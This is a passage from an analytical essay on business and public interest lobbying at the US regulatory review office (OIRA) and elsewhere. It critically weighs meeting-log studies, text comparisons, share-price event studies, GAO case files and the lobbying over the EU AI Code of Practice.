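Some of the remaining gap comes from which agencies' rules draw meetings. EPA rules drew 41% of the meetings. If they also made up 41% of the rules that groups lobbied on, and meetings had no effect, OIRA would still have changed about 73% of the rules with meetings and about 67% of the others, because it changes EPA rules so often. Rules with meetings would then be 9% more likely to change, which is nearly a third of the 29%.

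The length of a rule could explain more of the link between meetings and change. If each page has a 1% chance of needing some small correction during review, a 20-page rule has an 18% chance of being counted as "changed" and a 200-page rule has an 87% chance. Long rules probably also affect more companies and draw more meetings. A researcher would then find a strong link even if OIRA's staff ignored every visitor.

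Costly rules pose a similar problem. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA desk officer (not the Sidney Shapiro who wrote about inaction), responded to the Center in *CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). He argued that OIRA always suggests more changes to costlier rules because it acts as a balance to the agencies, and that this explained why it changed more rules under Obama, whose appointees proposed stricter ones. The same reasoning applies to meetings, since a costly rule gives OIRA a reason to intervene and companies a reason to visit.

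The Center also called OIRA a "one-way ratchet" that only weakens rules. It may have had good evidence for this from particular cases, but a yes-or-no code for whether a rule changed doesn't show whether the change weakened it, and the Center complained in the same announcement that OIRA does not disclose its changes.

The flaw in the code also weakens the case that meetings don't matter, because Balla, Deets and Maltzman relied on the code too. OIRA records the same outcome whether a rule loses a comma or a whole section. If lobbying mostly turns small edits into large ones, a study based on the code would find no effect where there was a big one. We can't learn much about influence from either result, and an article from the Cato Institute notes that quantitative research on OIRA's effect has tended to focus on these outcomes. To get around the problem, Haeder and Yackee compared the texts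 of draft and final rules.

Cattaneo (2022), in *Influenced or Influencer?*, reviewed the empirical studies and argued that there is little evidence of improper influence on OIRA, and at least as much evidence that the meetings improve rules. The first claim seems to describe the evidence correctly, but the lack of such evidence in the meeting logs is only weak support for thinking that nothing improper happens. A log of names, dates and documents would look much the same whether or not a visitor had hinted at a job or a campaign donation.

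### The missing baseline

Industry's share was 65%, compared with 12% for public interest groups. Whether industry is overrepresented depends on the share it would have if every affected party came, and there are several reasonable ways to estimate that.

Take the river rule again. Say it affects 40 utilities, four companies that make filters, six fishing and health groups, and a million people who live downstream. It costs the utilities $5 million each, or $200 million in total, and it is worth $300 to each resident, or $300 million in total. (Leave out the filter makers' profits and the groups' own stakes.)

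- If every affected organization sent one person, industry would have 44 of 50 visitors, or 88%.
- If each side's share matched its share of the money at stake, industry would have 40%.
- If every affected person had an equal claim to a seat, industry would have almost none.

The 65% figure is too low by the first standard and too high by the other two. The Center wanted OIRA to hear from "even a rough equivalence" of organizations that support protective rules, which implies a baseline of about half. That is a defensible view of what officials need to decide well, but it isn't an estimate of who has a stake.

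Stuart Shapiro replied that nobody could cite a case of OIRA turning away a public interest group. He had also heard Sally Katzen, a former OIRA head, say that she used to beg such groups to request meetings and got little response. Sunstein gave a similar account in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA and the Public* (2013). He agreed that well over half of the people who came in about environmental rules were from industry, but he called the charge of capture "baseless".

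If they are right, the log reflects who asks for meetings, and the dispute is about why public interest groups ask less often. The Center blamed a lack of resources. Shapiro disagreed, arguing that a group that can afford to comment or sue can afford a meeting, because lobbyists at OIRA often repeat points from their public comments and legal briefs.

This is fair about the cost of the meeting itself, since industry still held most of the meetings after they moved to telephone or online. But a group also has to notice that a draft has arrived. A trade association can pay someone to watch OIRA's website, while a health charity that follows thirty issues may find out after the review is over. So even if OIRA treats all requests equally, groups can have quite unequal chances of making one. Public interest groups may also judge the meetings a poor use of their time, either because they think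 OIRA is hostile or because the agency's draft already gives them most of what they want.

A more practical baseline would be the agency's own docket. For each rule that drew meetings, researchers could compare the organizations that met with OIRA to those that filed comments. If industry made up 60% of the commenters and 80% of the visitors, the review stage would have added to the imbalance. Comments are not a neutral sample either, since interest groups dominate them, but the comparison would at least separate what happens at OIRA from what happened before the rule got there.

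### When the drafts favor industry

If groups meet with reviewers mainly because they dislike a draft, a president who repeals rules should draw different visitors from one who writes them. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*, by political scientist Rachel Potter, provides some evidence on this by comparing the first years of Obama and Trump.

OIRA averaged 2.2 meetings a week in Obama's first year and 3.9 in Trump's, although it reviewed fewer significant rules under Trump.

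| Agency whose rule was under review | Obama's first year | Trump's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 62 | 94 |
| Health and Human Services | 15 | 53 |
| Labor | 2 | 31 |
| All others | 34 | 26 |

All three named agencies were repealing or delaying rules. The Labor Department's plan to postpone its "fiduciary rule", which sets the duties of people who give retirement advice, drew 15 meetings. Across the other agencies, the number of meetings fell.

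The mix of visitors also changed. Businesses and trade associations still held most meetings overall, but on rules that repealed or delayed earlier ones, nonprofit groups held 1.2 meetings for every business meeting. For example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, met with OIRA to challenge the technical assumptions behind the repeal of the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power plants.

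This is the best evidence in the log studies that attendance depends on who stands to lose from a draft. It weakens the argument that public interest groups can't get meetings with OIRA, because many of them did once they had a reason to. Part of industry's 65% share between 2001 and 2011 therefore probably reflects the kinds of rules agencies were writing. Still, one year of each presidency is a small sample, and a well-known repeal may draw nonprofit groups that would never hear about an obscure technical rule. Nonprofits' lead on these rules was also narrow compared with industry's lead in the Center's data.

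More meetings did not bring more attention from the White House. The average meeting had four OMB officials under Obama and three under Trump, and the number from other White House offices fell from 0.5 to 0.25. Potter also warned that well-connected groups can take their case to political appointees above OIRA, and that these contacts are much harder for outsiders to track. A company that can get such a meeting may skip the logged one. If companies do this more than charities, the log understates industry's access in a way that recoding the entries can't correct.

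Researchers could test Potter's explanation again using meetings held since 2025. Ballotpedia's 2026 tables count OIRA's completed reviews by month and outcome, but they don't count meetings. If groups come mainly to fight drafts they dislike, the latest round of deregulation should have raised the nonprofits' share of meetings. But deregulatory rules get shorter reviews, which could lower that share because groups run out of time to meet. To separate these two effects, researchers would need data on requests that never led to a meeting as well as on the meetings themselves. They should also count meetings about independent agencies' rules separately, since those rules are new to OIRA and bring new visitors.

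### Access in Brussels

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, is a useful contrast because its officials have more freedom to choose whom they meet. The news service Table.Media analyzed meetings held by Commissioners' private offices, as reported by The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns for more equal access to lobbying. In 2025, 69% of the meetings were with business (40% with individual companies and 29% with trade associations). Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) had 16%, down from 22% during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president. In the office of Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge of simplifying EU rules, 84% of meetings were with businesses or professional associations and 7% were with NGOs.

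The European figure of 69% isn't comparable to the Center's American figure of 65%. The European one counts meetings on any subject, while the American one counts people who came to discuss particular rules.

As both governments turned toward deregulation, NGOs' share of meetings rose in Washington and fell in Brussels. One likely reason is that OIRA accepts everyone who asks, while a Commissioner's office can refuse requests or invite the people it wants to hear from. If so, accepting every request protects groups that the government disagrees with, even though industry still gets most of the meetings. But two cases aren't enough to establish this. European NGOs may have asked for fewer meetings, or businesses may have asked for many more.

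Another dispute in Brussels was over rules for AI developers. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice lays out how they can comply. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting of the EU AI Code, drawing on interviews and lobbying papers. They found that technology companies had more access to the process than other participants, "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies they named. Corporate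 Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach".

Others made related complaints that summer. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups were about to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

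A headcount would be close to useless here. Five companies made up only half a percent of the 1,000 participants, but the campaign groups complained that the companies had a better kind of contact than everyone else. Studies of OIRA's log have the same problem, since they give equal weight to an hour with a senior official and a short call with a junior one.

There is also a reasonable case for giving developers extra time. Only a few companies build the most capable models, they have to follow the code if they sign it, and they know things about their systems that the drafters don't. These reasons would justify holding technical sessions with developers, but not keeping their arguments from critics who might have spotted a mistake.

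Proof that the companies had access doesn't prove that they weakened the code. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code, so the drafters were under pressure from a government as well as from companies. They may also have dropped some provisions because those provisions were bad. The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Their signatures don't prove that the code was weakened, because companies might sign a strict code to make compliance simpler. The experts produced several drafts, so researchers could check which passages changed after a company objected and whether the new wording matched what the company had asked for.

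## How rules change after meetings: text comparisons and share prices

Researchers have used two methods to work around the limits of OIRA's yes-or-no code. Haeder and Yackee compared the wording of rules before and after OIRA's review, and others have checked whether companies' share prices rose after meetings with officials. The share-price studies concern the Federal Reserve and the White House as a whole, rather than OIRA specifically.

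### Comparing the draft with the published rule

Haeder and Yackee had data on 1,526 final rules, 126 of which drew lobbying during the final review. Because of gaps in OMB's records, their statistical estimates cover 1,515 rules, 119 of them with lobbying.

For the rules that drew lobbying, the researchers compared the draft final rule with the published rule using WCopyfind, a free plagiarism detection program. It calculates the percentage of text that was added or deleted, ignoring moved passages and small changes in punctuation and formatting. The scores ranged from 1% to 86%. The median was 11%, but some rules that agencies largely rewrote raised the mean to 18.4%.

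This is much better than a yes-or-no code, but the amount of text changed doesn't show how important the changes are. If the EPA loosened the cap in the river rule from 5 micrograms per liter to 50, it would add a single zero and the score would barely move. If it rewrote its long summary of the public comments, the score would jump, even though the rewrite wouldn't affect power plants. Haeder and Yackee therefore also read the changes, rated each rule's as minor, moderate or major, and weighted the scores by these ratings. The results stayed the same, which makes it less likely that trivial rewording explains their findings. But if the weight simply multiplies the score by up to three, adding the zero would still have almost no effect on it.

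One of their examples shows how much a few words can matter. The Food and Drug Administration sent OMB a rule on medicines that use ozone-depleting substances. Several pharmaceutical groups lobbied on it, but no public interest group did. One of the pharmaceutical groups gave officials a document whose first substantive paragraph asked for more time for a common asthma drug, and the published rule gave that drug an extra year.

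For the Social Security judges, the published rule also dropped a minimum number of cases to process each year. Their union brought no documents to its meeting with OMB, but many members had already raised their concerns in public comments, so the objection would have been on file without the meeting. Haeder and Yackee treat both cases as suggestive, which seems right. The asthma case is stronger because the change matches a specific written request.

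### Why they studied the last review

Haeder and Yackee studied the final review instead of the earlier one partly because, by then, the agency has responded to public comments and the White House has had at least two chances to get its way, through any earlier formal review and through informal contact with the agency. If the draft also reflects most of what the White House wants, lobbying becomes a more plausible explanation for later changes. If lobbyists had succeeded earlier, there would be less influence left to find at this stage, so they call their estimate a "floor" for groups' influence.

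Their results give this some support. Each additional earlier review of a rule by OMB was associated with three to four points less change at the end, as we would expect if the earlier formal reviews had settled some of the disputes.

But the size of the late changes complicates the argument. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Haeder and Yackee asked why agencies make such broad changes so late, when the White House could have raised its concerns earlier. One answer they offered is business lobbying. Another possibility is that the White House and other agencies only read a rule closely once it is about to become law, in which case many of the late changes reflect their wishes after all. Treating the estimate as a "floor" also assumes that the link between lobbying and change is causal. If some third factor produces part of the link, the true effect could be below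 the estimate.

### The two-stage model

Groups choose which rules to lobby on, so studying only those rules can mislead a researcher. Suppose lobbyists were drawn to both an expensive EPA rule, which would have attracted them regardless of its details, and a cheap, obscure rule that was unlikely to attract anyone. Something the data don't record probably drew them to the obscure rule, and it may also have led OMB to rewrite that rule.

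Haeder and Yackee used a standard method for this problem, named after the economist James Heckman. In the first stage, they used all 1,515 rules to estimate each rule's chance of drawing lobbyists. EPA rules, economically significant rules, rules that required an analysis of effects on small organizations, and rules that OMB had reviewed before were all more likely to draw them. The model turns these chances into a correction term, which is larger for rules that drew lobbyists against the odds. The second stage covers only the 119 rules with lobbying and fits an equation of this form:

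*change score = a + b × (amount of lobbying) + c × (correction term) + controls*

The key number is *b*, the extra change that goes with each additional group, firm or meeting. The controls include the number of OMB reviews, the average number of OMB officials at the meetings, how long the review lasted, the rule's length and economic significance, and which president was in office.

The results were similar without the correction, and standard tests indicated that the model didn't need it. The correction also addresses only why some rules drew lobbyists and others didn't, not why one rule drew three groups and another drew 40, which is the variation that *b* depends on.

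The second stage leaves out rules without lobbying, so the study doesn't show how much text changes when nobody meets with OMB. In a 2015 article for Good Authority, the authors wrote that OIRA is more likely to suggest changes to a rule when groups lobby on it. The text comparison can't establish this because it only compares rules that drew more lobbying with rules that drew less.

### How large the estimates are

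Haeder and Yackee estimated the effect of each kind of lobbying in a separate model, so the rows below can't be added together. The last column shows the estimate multiplied by the average amount of that kind of lobbying.

| Kind of lobbying | Extra change for each one (points) | Standard error | Average per rule | Extra change at the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest groups | 0.58 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
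| Lobbying firms | 1.94 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Meetings with only industry groups | 2.28 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Meetings with only public interest groups | 4.96 | 3.27 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If 20 groups lobby on the river rule, the model predicts 20 × 0.577 = 11.5 percentage points of extra change, rounded to 12 in the paper. A rule that would otherwise have changed by 11% would then change by about 23%.

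That would be a big effect, but 20 groups is far more than the average of 5.7. With the average number of groups, the extra change is 3.3 points, less than a fifth of the average score of 18.4. If the model is right, most of the rewriting during final review has little to do with how many groups attend.

The paper's other illustrations also use unusually heavy lobbying. Haeder and Yackee report an 18-point rise when the number of industry-only meetings is at its "midpoint", which is eight meetings on one rule. That is half the maximum of 16 and about five times the average. They also report a 16-point rise for lobbying by groups that are top campaign donors, measured by the number of congressional campaigns in which a group was the largest contributor. The midpoint of that measure is about 320 campaigns. The average is 35 campaigns, where the rise is 1.7 points.

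### Does business do better than public interest groups?

The study is best known for contrasting business groups, which seemed to get changes when they lobbied alone, with public interest groups, which didn't. The Center for Progressive Reform took this as a sign of OIRA's "inherent antiregulatory bias" in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* (2015). Three years later, Haeder and Yackee wrote in *When US presidents push for regulatory reform* that business interests were "much more successful" than public interest groups in getting changes.

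The estimates don't show that industry meetings have a larger effect than public interest meetings. The estimated effect is 4.96 points per meeting for public interest groups and 2.28 for industry, but the public interest estimate is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.0 points for industry and from about −1.4 to 11.4 for public interest groups. The data are therefore compatible with public interest meetings having no effect, or several times the effect of industry meetings.

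The study doesn't show that the effects for business and public interest groups differ, so we can't claim that either side does better. The gap between the two estimates is 2.7 points in favor of public interest groups, which is smaller than its standard error of √(0.88² + 3.27²), or about 3.4. This calculation treats the estimates as independent, which is only roughly right because they come from the same rules.

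The imprecision comes from having so few cases. The averages in the table imply about 194 industry-only meetings across the 119 rules, but only about 28 with public interest groups alone. Haeder and Yackee wrote in The Regulatory Review that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only "a handful of cases". With so few cases, we don't know what happens when these groups lobby unopposed, but readers have mostly concluded that nothing happens.

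Haeder and Yackee also compared meetings by political leaning, classing a group as Democratic or Republican if more than 80% of its campaign donations went to that party. Each meeting with only Democratic-leaning groups was associated with 8.4 points more change, and each with only Republican-leaning groups with 9.5 points more. These estimates are also imprecise, since they rest on around 16 and 13 meetings respectively, but there is no sign in them that OMB listened to only one side.

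Another problem is that the paper's industry measure counts any meeting at which only industry groups were present, even if other groups lobbied on the same rule. If the utilities hold two meetings on the river rule and a fishing group holds its own, the utilities' meetings still count as industry-only. A separate measure, of whether everyone who lobbied on a rule was the same type of group, showed no clear effect, and its estimate pointed toward less change. So the prediction that OMB responds more to unopposed lobbying did poorly in its most direct test. We can't tell from the results whether OMB treats meetings as signals or fears complaints from business more than complaints from others.

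Business may still get more out of OIRA overall, because it has far more meetings with the office. If each meeting has the same modest effect, business will account for far more of the changes. That would be an advantage in access, which is a different complaint from saying that OIRA ignores the other side.

### Direction and controversy

Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whom the changes helped, because the score has no direction. Haeder and Yackee's 2015 article for Good Authority describes a case with a clear direction, a rule on disability and air travel. Only major airlines and their trade association lobbied on it. The published version exempted some aircraft from having to carry an onboard wheelchair, relaxed the requirements for accessible terminals and reduced the number of armrests that had to be movable. These changes appear to be what industry wanted, but Haeder and Yackee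 chose the rule as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often changes go that way.

The more basic difficulty is that controversy could cause both lobbying and rewriting. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *The Lobbying You Have Never Heard Of*, call it "no surprise" that intense lobbying occurs on controversial rules. Suppose lobbying has no effect. Quiet rules draw two groups each and change by 15%, while controversial rules draw ten groups each and change by 20%, because the White House and other agencies have more objections to them. A researcher who compared them would still find 5 points more change for 8 more groups, or about 0.6 points per group, which is almost exactly the published estimate.

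The controls remove some of this. Expensive rules and rules with repeated reviews are presumably more controversial, and the model accounts for both. But it does not include how strongly other agencies objected to a draft or how much press attention the draft got. Haeder and Yackee say that the association "may or may not be causal".

A better test might compare groups that met with OIRA to groups whose meetings OIRA canceled because the review ended first. Researchers could use each group's public comments to list what it wanted, then check whether the groups that got meetings got more of what they wanted. Controversy would affect both sets of groups, so this comparison would come closer to isolating the effect of the meeting, although groups that ask late may be less organized.

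### Is OIRA a partisan or a moderator?

Haeder and Yackee's later paper, *Presidentially Directed Policy Change* (2018), tests two ideas about how presidents use OIRA and whose rules it changes. If OIRA acts as a partisan, it should change rules most when the agency's politics differ from the president's, so George W. Bush's reviewers would rewrite the EPA's rules and Obama's would rewrite the Defense Department's. If it acts as a moderator, it should rein in agencies at both ends of the political spectrum and leave those in the middle alone.

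The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?* describes a study of almost 1,500 final rules from 2005 to 2011. The researchers classified agencies as liberal, conservative or neither in two ways, one based on the opinions of experts on the bureaucracy and the other on the views of federal executives. They separately examined 115 rules that drew lobbying.

The results supported neither idea. Under both presidents, OIRA was more likely to change rules from liberal agencies, such as the EPA and the Labor Department, and changed more of the text in those rules. Haeder and Yackee suggested a "provocative third possibility", that presidents of both parties use OIRA to deregulate.

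The result under Obama is hard to reconcile with a partisan OIRA, because his reviewers made the most changes to rules from the agencies closest to his own politics. It is weaker evidence of deregulation, because the changes may not have loosened the rules. In their 2018 article for Good Authority, the authors acknowledged that they couldn't know the direction of the changes without cataloguing them, and that Republican presidents might weaken these rules while Democrats toughen them. Stuart Shapiro's point that OIRA changes costlier rules more could also explain the result, since liberal agencies tend to write rules that impose large costs on companies. To separate these explanations, someone would have to read the changes and code whether each one made the rule stricter.

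### What happened to the shares of companies that met the Federal Reserve

Share prices can indicate whether a rule change helped or hurt a company. If investors learn that a new rule is better for a bank than they expected, the bank's shares should rise within minutes. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used this reaction to study rules that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote under the Dodd–Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis.

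The Federal Reserve had promised to log meetings about these rules held by its staff as well as its senior officials. Libgober collected 904 logs and matched 770 to particular rules, often by working out what a vague phrase referred to. He was able to date the announcements of 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones to the minute, using the time each press release went online.

Some shares jump around more than others, so he scaled each price change by how much the share normally moves:

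*standardized return = (price after t minutes − price at the announcement) ÷ (usual movement per minute × √t)*

If a share usually moves by 4 cents a minute, its usual movement over 100 minutes is 4 × √100 = 40 cents, so a rise of 20 cents over that time scores 0.5. A single share will often move that much by chance, but an average of 0.5 across many companies is much less likely to happen by chance.

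He compared the companies that met with the Federal Reserve before a proposal to all their direct competitors that did not lobby on the rule, and also to only the most similar of those competitors. He judged similarity by market value, spending on lobbying and campaigns, the number of lawyers on the board and in senior management, and the number of analysts who followed the company. For instance, he matched JPMorgan with Bank of America on one rule and with Citigroup on another.

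Half an hour after a proposal came out, the shares of companies that had met with officials were up by about 0.5 on this scale. Their closest competitors' shares were up by between a quarter and a third, and those of the full set of competitors by less. The gap between the companies that met and their closest competitors was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or two to three times its standard error. It was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total.

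Comments were linked to smaller share price gains than meetings were. When the final rules came out, the shares of companies that had commented moved almost exactly like those of their closest competitors.

Libgober argues that meetings held before a proposal reach the right people while those people can still change their plans. His main example is the Federal Reserve's cap on the fees that banks earn from debit card payments. Staff in one division attended most of the early meetings, while Ben Bernanke, the chairman, attended one. The staff chose a fixed price cap and surveyed 131 banks about their costs. When they presented a cap of 12 cents per transaction, several governors doubted that the Federal Reserve should be setting prices at all. Banks protested, and the Federal Reserve received about 11,000 comments. It kept the price cap but raised it to about 21 cents.

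Libgober rightly stresses that the staff's early choice survived all this, but the case only partly fits his theory. The cap nearly doubled after the proposal, and the size of the cap may matter as much to a bank as the form of the rule.

If he is right about timing, the result doesn't apply directly to OIRA, where visitors arrive after the agency has written a draft. The closest equivalent in his data is a meeting held after the proposal, for which the estimates are negative and far too imprecise to interpret. His theory may apply better to AI safety institutes, where a developer hoping to influence an evaluation would do best to talk to the staff while they are still deciding what to test.

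Several checks support a link between the rules and the price movements. At randomly chosen times, the same companies had average returns near zero. Companies that had lobbied on some rules did about as well as passive competitors on rules they hadn't lobbied on, so they weren't simply companies whose shares rise whenever a rule comes out. Libgober also read 215 comment letters and checked whether the Federal Reserve granted the first three requests in each. It granted at least part of one request in about three-quarters of the letters. An hour after the final rule came out, the companies behind those letters averaged 0.13 on the scale, while companies whose requests had all failed averaged −0.15.

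These checks leave one serious alternative explanation. The companies with the most to fear from a rule are the most likely to ask for a meeting, and investors may have marked down their shares the most beforehand. If the proposal then turns out milder than expected, for whatever reason, their shares will recover the most. Matching by size and lobbying budget doesn't rule this out, because two banks of the same size can depend on debit card fees to very different degrees. Libgober himself raises the possibility of such a "relief rally" and treats his results as descriptive. The gap can also understate what a meeting achieved, because if one company wins a concession for the whole industry, its competitors' shares rise too.

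A gain for shareholders also does not mean that the public lost. The Federal Reserve decided that American Express and PayPal did not run debit card networks, which spared them the price cap. In Libgober's view, this decision was arguably good for competition.

### Visits to the White House

*All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) covers executives' meetings with senior officials at the White House on any subject. Brown and Huang used the visitor logs for 2009 to 2015 to find 2,401 meetings with executives from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. Companies were more likely to get a meeting if they were larger, spent more on lobbying or had given more to Obama's campaigns.

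Brown and Huang then measured abnormal returns, meaning how much a share gained beyond its expected return. These returns averaged 0.38% from the day before a meeting to ten days after it, or $38 million for a company worth $10 billion. The average was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent and 0.27% for the rest. Shares also rose around the time the White House released the logs, especially if the press hadn't already reported the visit.

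Twelve days is a long window compared with Libgober's few hours, and plenty of other news can arrive in that time. Executives may also be more likely to visit when their company is about to announce something good. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 provides a better test, because it suddenly reduced the value of knowing people in the Obama administration. Over the next three days, shares in companies with access to that administration did about 0.7% worse than those of similar companies, after adjusting for campaign contributions, lobbying and government contracts. The timing of visits is less likely to explain this result. But companies on good terms with the Obama administration may also have been the ones that gained most from its policies, in which case their shares would have done worse even if no executive had visited.

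Brown and Huang found that companies won more government contracts after their visits, but the contracts seem to explain little of the rise in their share prices. According to the Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends*, a summary of the 2017 working paper, the extra profits from these contracts were worth about 0.09% of the average company's share value, around a ninth of the rise over the 51 days surrounding a visit. Brown and Huang also report that visitors got more favorable regulatory treatment, which would be closer to what OIRA's critics fear. But they measured this by the tone of news about regulation, which can become more favorable without any change to the rules.

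## Case files and accounts by officials

The file on a single rule can sometimes show what happened to that rule, which a link between meetings and changes across hundreds of rules can't. The file may contain the company's request, the draft before and after review, and the emails in between. Officials who took part can add details that nobody wrote down. Both sources are selective, because auditors and journalists choose which files to open and officials choose what to tell.

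### What Congress's auditors found in the files

The most careful study of this kind is *Rulemaking* (2003), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. Between July 2001 and June 2002, OIRA finished 642 reviews, and in 393 of them the rule changed, went back to the agency or was withdrawn. GAO examined 85 of these, from the nine health, safety and environmental offices with the most such rules. Its staff read the agencies' and OIRA's files on each rule and interviewed agency officials to find out who had asked for what.

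OIRA coded 71 of the 85 rules as "changed," but the files show that this code can mean little. In 17 of the 71, OIRA's suggestions altered the rule's scope, impact, or estimated costs and benefits. In 34, they mostly added explanations or requests for public comment. In the other 20, OIRA suggested minor edits or nothing. For one rule on certifying safety inspectors, it wanted the agency to delete a redundant sentence and correct the number of an executive order.

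OIRA also sent seven rules back for reconsideration and had an agency withdraw one. GAO therefore concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85 rules, or 29%, which is lower than the "more than a third" in the Congressional Research Service's account.

GAO then looked for meetings or letters between outside parties and OIRA about those 25 rules, and found some for 11. Regulated companies or their representatives took part in all 11 cases, and public interest groups in three. In seven of the 11, at least some of OIRA's recommendations resembled what the regulated parties had asked for. These seven included all three cases with public interest groups, but OIRA's actions did not appear to match those groups' suggestions in any of the three. GAO did not conclude that the contacts had influenced OIRA, which might have reached the same views without them.

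In a later investigation of OIRA, the news organization ProPublica cited the study as finding that regulated parties "frequently get what they want" after meetings. That overstates the finding, because OIRA recommended only some of what the companies wanted in these cases, never all. A company with a long list of requests will often see one granted by coincidence. Suppose the utilities make ten requests about the river rule, and OIRA's economists had a 10% chance of suggesting each one anyway. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which is close to seven out of 11 (64%). The real chances are unknown, but a partial match is weak evidence of influence.

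Individual files are more informative than the count. One concerned power plants, which can kill fish when they draw in water for cooling. Electric companies asked OIRA to let plants limit the harm in ways suited to each site, while an environmental group wanted uniform national standards. OIRA recommended a version that included site-specific options.

| Estimate per year | EPA's draft | OIRA's alternative |
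|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $890 million | $735 million |
| Costs | $610 million | $280 million |
| Net benefits | $280 million | $455 million |

On these figures, the alternative gave up $155 million in benefits to save $330 million in costs. Clinton's order directs agencies to seek the largest net benefits, so OIRA had a good reason to prefer the alternative even without any lobbying.

The manganese case is harder to explain as coincidence. The EPA planned to add manganese to a list of hazardous constituents of waste. Industry objected in public comments, and the EPA considered the objections but kept manganese in its draft final rule. Steel manufacturers and a chemical company then wrote to OIRA and met with its officials. OIRA's main suggestion was to put off the decision on manganese, and the EPA did so. OIRA might have suggested this without the meetings, since it could have read the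 same comments and agreed with them. But the companies had already lost this argument at the EPA, and OIRA's review gave them a second chance. GAO learned of one meeting from a letter because OIRA's log did not list it at the time.

In the other four cases, GAO saw no resemblance between what companies wanted and what OIRA did. Two of the four cases concern the same rule, and GAO's reading of it is debatable. Companies wanted OIRA to send back a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on aircraft repair stations so that the FAA would have to redo most of the process. OIRA had the FAA withdraw the rule, later returned it for unrelated reasons, and cleared the same draft on the third attempt. The companies did not get their changes, but FAA officials told GAO that the withdrawal was due to "concerns from industry and the State Department", so the companies may have won a delay.

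### Cargo pilots and silica dust

Another FAA rule set rest requirements for pilots. ProPublica reports that FedEx, UPS and other air-freight companies told OIRA during its review that the rule would cost them far more in labor than the value of the pilots and aircraft lost in crashes caused by fatigue. The FAA then exempted cargo pilots, and ProPublica says OIRA persuaded it to.

The rival explanation is that OIRA's economists would have noticed this without the companies' help. A cargo plane carries few people, so an analysis that counts mainly deaths prevented will tend to find small benefits from resting its pilots. The order of events would help settle the matter. The companies probably made little difference if OIRA's staff questioned the cargo provisions before the first meeting, but the case for influence would be much stronger if the staff first raised the issue afterward and used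 the companies' figures.

The silica dispute was about a delay. Silica dust, which workers breathe in during mining and cement manufacturing, causes an incurable lung disease. In February 2011 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent OIRA a proposal to lower the permitted levels. Industry argued that the costs far outweighed the benefits. The review lasted two and a half years. ProPublica found that OIRA held nine meetings with industry in that time, one with unions and one with health advocates. OSHA did not issue a final rule until 2016.

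OSHA expected the rule to save 700 lives a year. If the final rule was delayed by the full length of the review, that estimate implies about 1,750 preventable deaths. Comparing texts would not reveal this harm, since a rule can be delayed for years without any change to its wording.

The delay may have caused some of the meetings, since a long review gives lobbyists more time to visit, so the count of nine against two is less damning than it looks. Labor advocates instead said the rule, which the US Chamber of Commerce opposed, was delayed to keep it out of the 2012 presidential campaign. Some evidence supports this. ProPublica describes a study for the Administrative Conference, a federal agency that examines how other agencies work. In the study, senior EPA employees said officials had passed on verbal instructions from the White House to hold back rules before the election unless they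 were absolutely necessary, for instance because of a court deadline, or plainly uncontroversial.

The delays were also widespread. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor and former EPA official, reports in *A Pen, a Phone, and the US Code* (2014) that the average review took 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Nine meetings about silica can't explain a slowdown across the government. The average was highest after the election, but we would expect this if OIRA had started to release rules it had been holding.

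So the election seems a better explanation than the meetings. Industry still had some influence, though. The silica rule was awkward for the campaign largely because businesses opposed it so loudly, and they would have done that without visiting OIRA.

### The asthma drug and the judges

Haeder and Yackee's two best examples, the asthma drug and the Social Security hearings, also have plausible rival explanations. The extra year for the asthma drug matched a narrow request from a pharmaceutical group, so coincidence is less likely than in GAO's cases. But patients who depend on a drug need time to switch, so the Food and Drug Administration had its own reason to grant an extension. If doctors or patients had asked for the same extra year in public comments, the meeting would matter much less.

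The Social Security Administration cut its scheduling program back to a pilot after its judges' union objected. The judges lobbying against the program were the ones who would have to make it work. An agency that expects its own judges to resist a program has a good reason to pilot it first, even if OMB says nothing.

This case shows that others besides companies can get changes late in the process. We can infer little from it about how ordinary public interest groups fare, because few of them employ the people who will carry out the rule.

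All four cases were written up because something notable happened. Haeder and Yackee picked theirs to illustrate a statistical result, and ProPublica was investigating complaints about OIRA. Nobody has written up the far more numerous meetings after which the agency's draft rule stayed the same. The cases therefore show how a request could succeed, but we can't use them to estimate how often requests do.

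### Sunstein's view from OIRA

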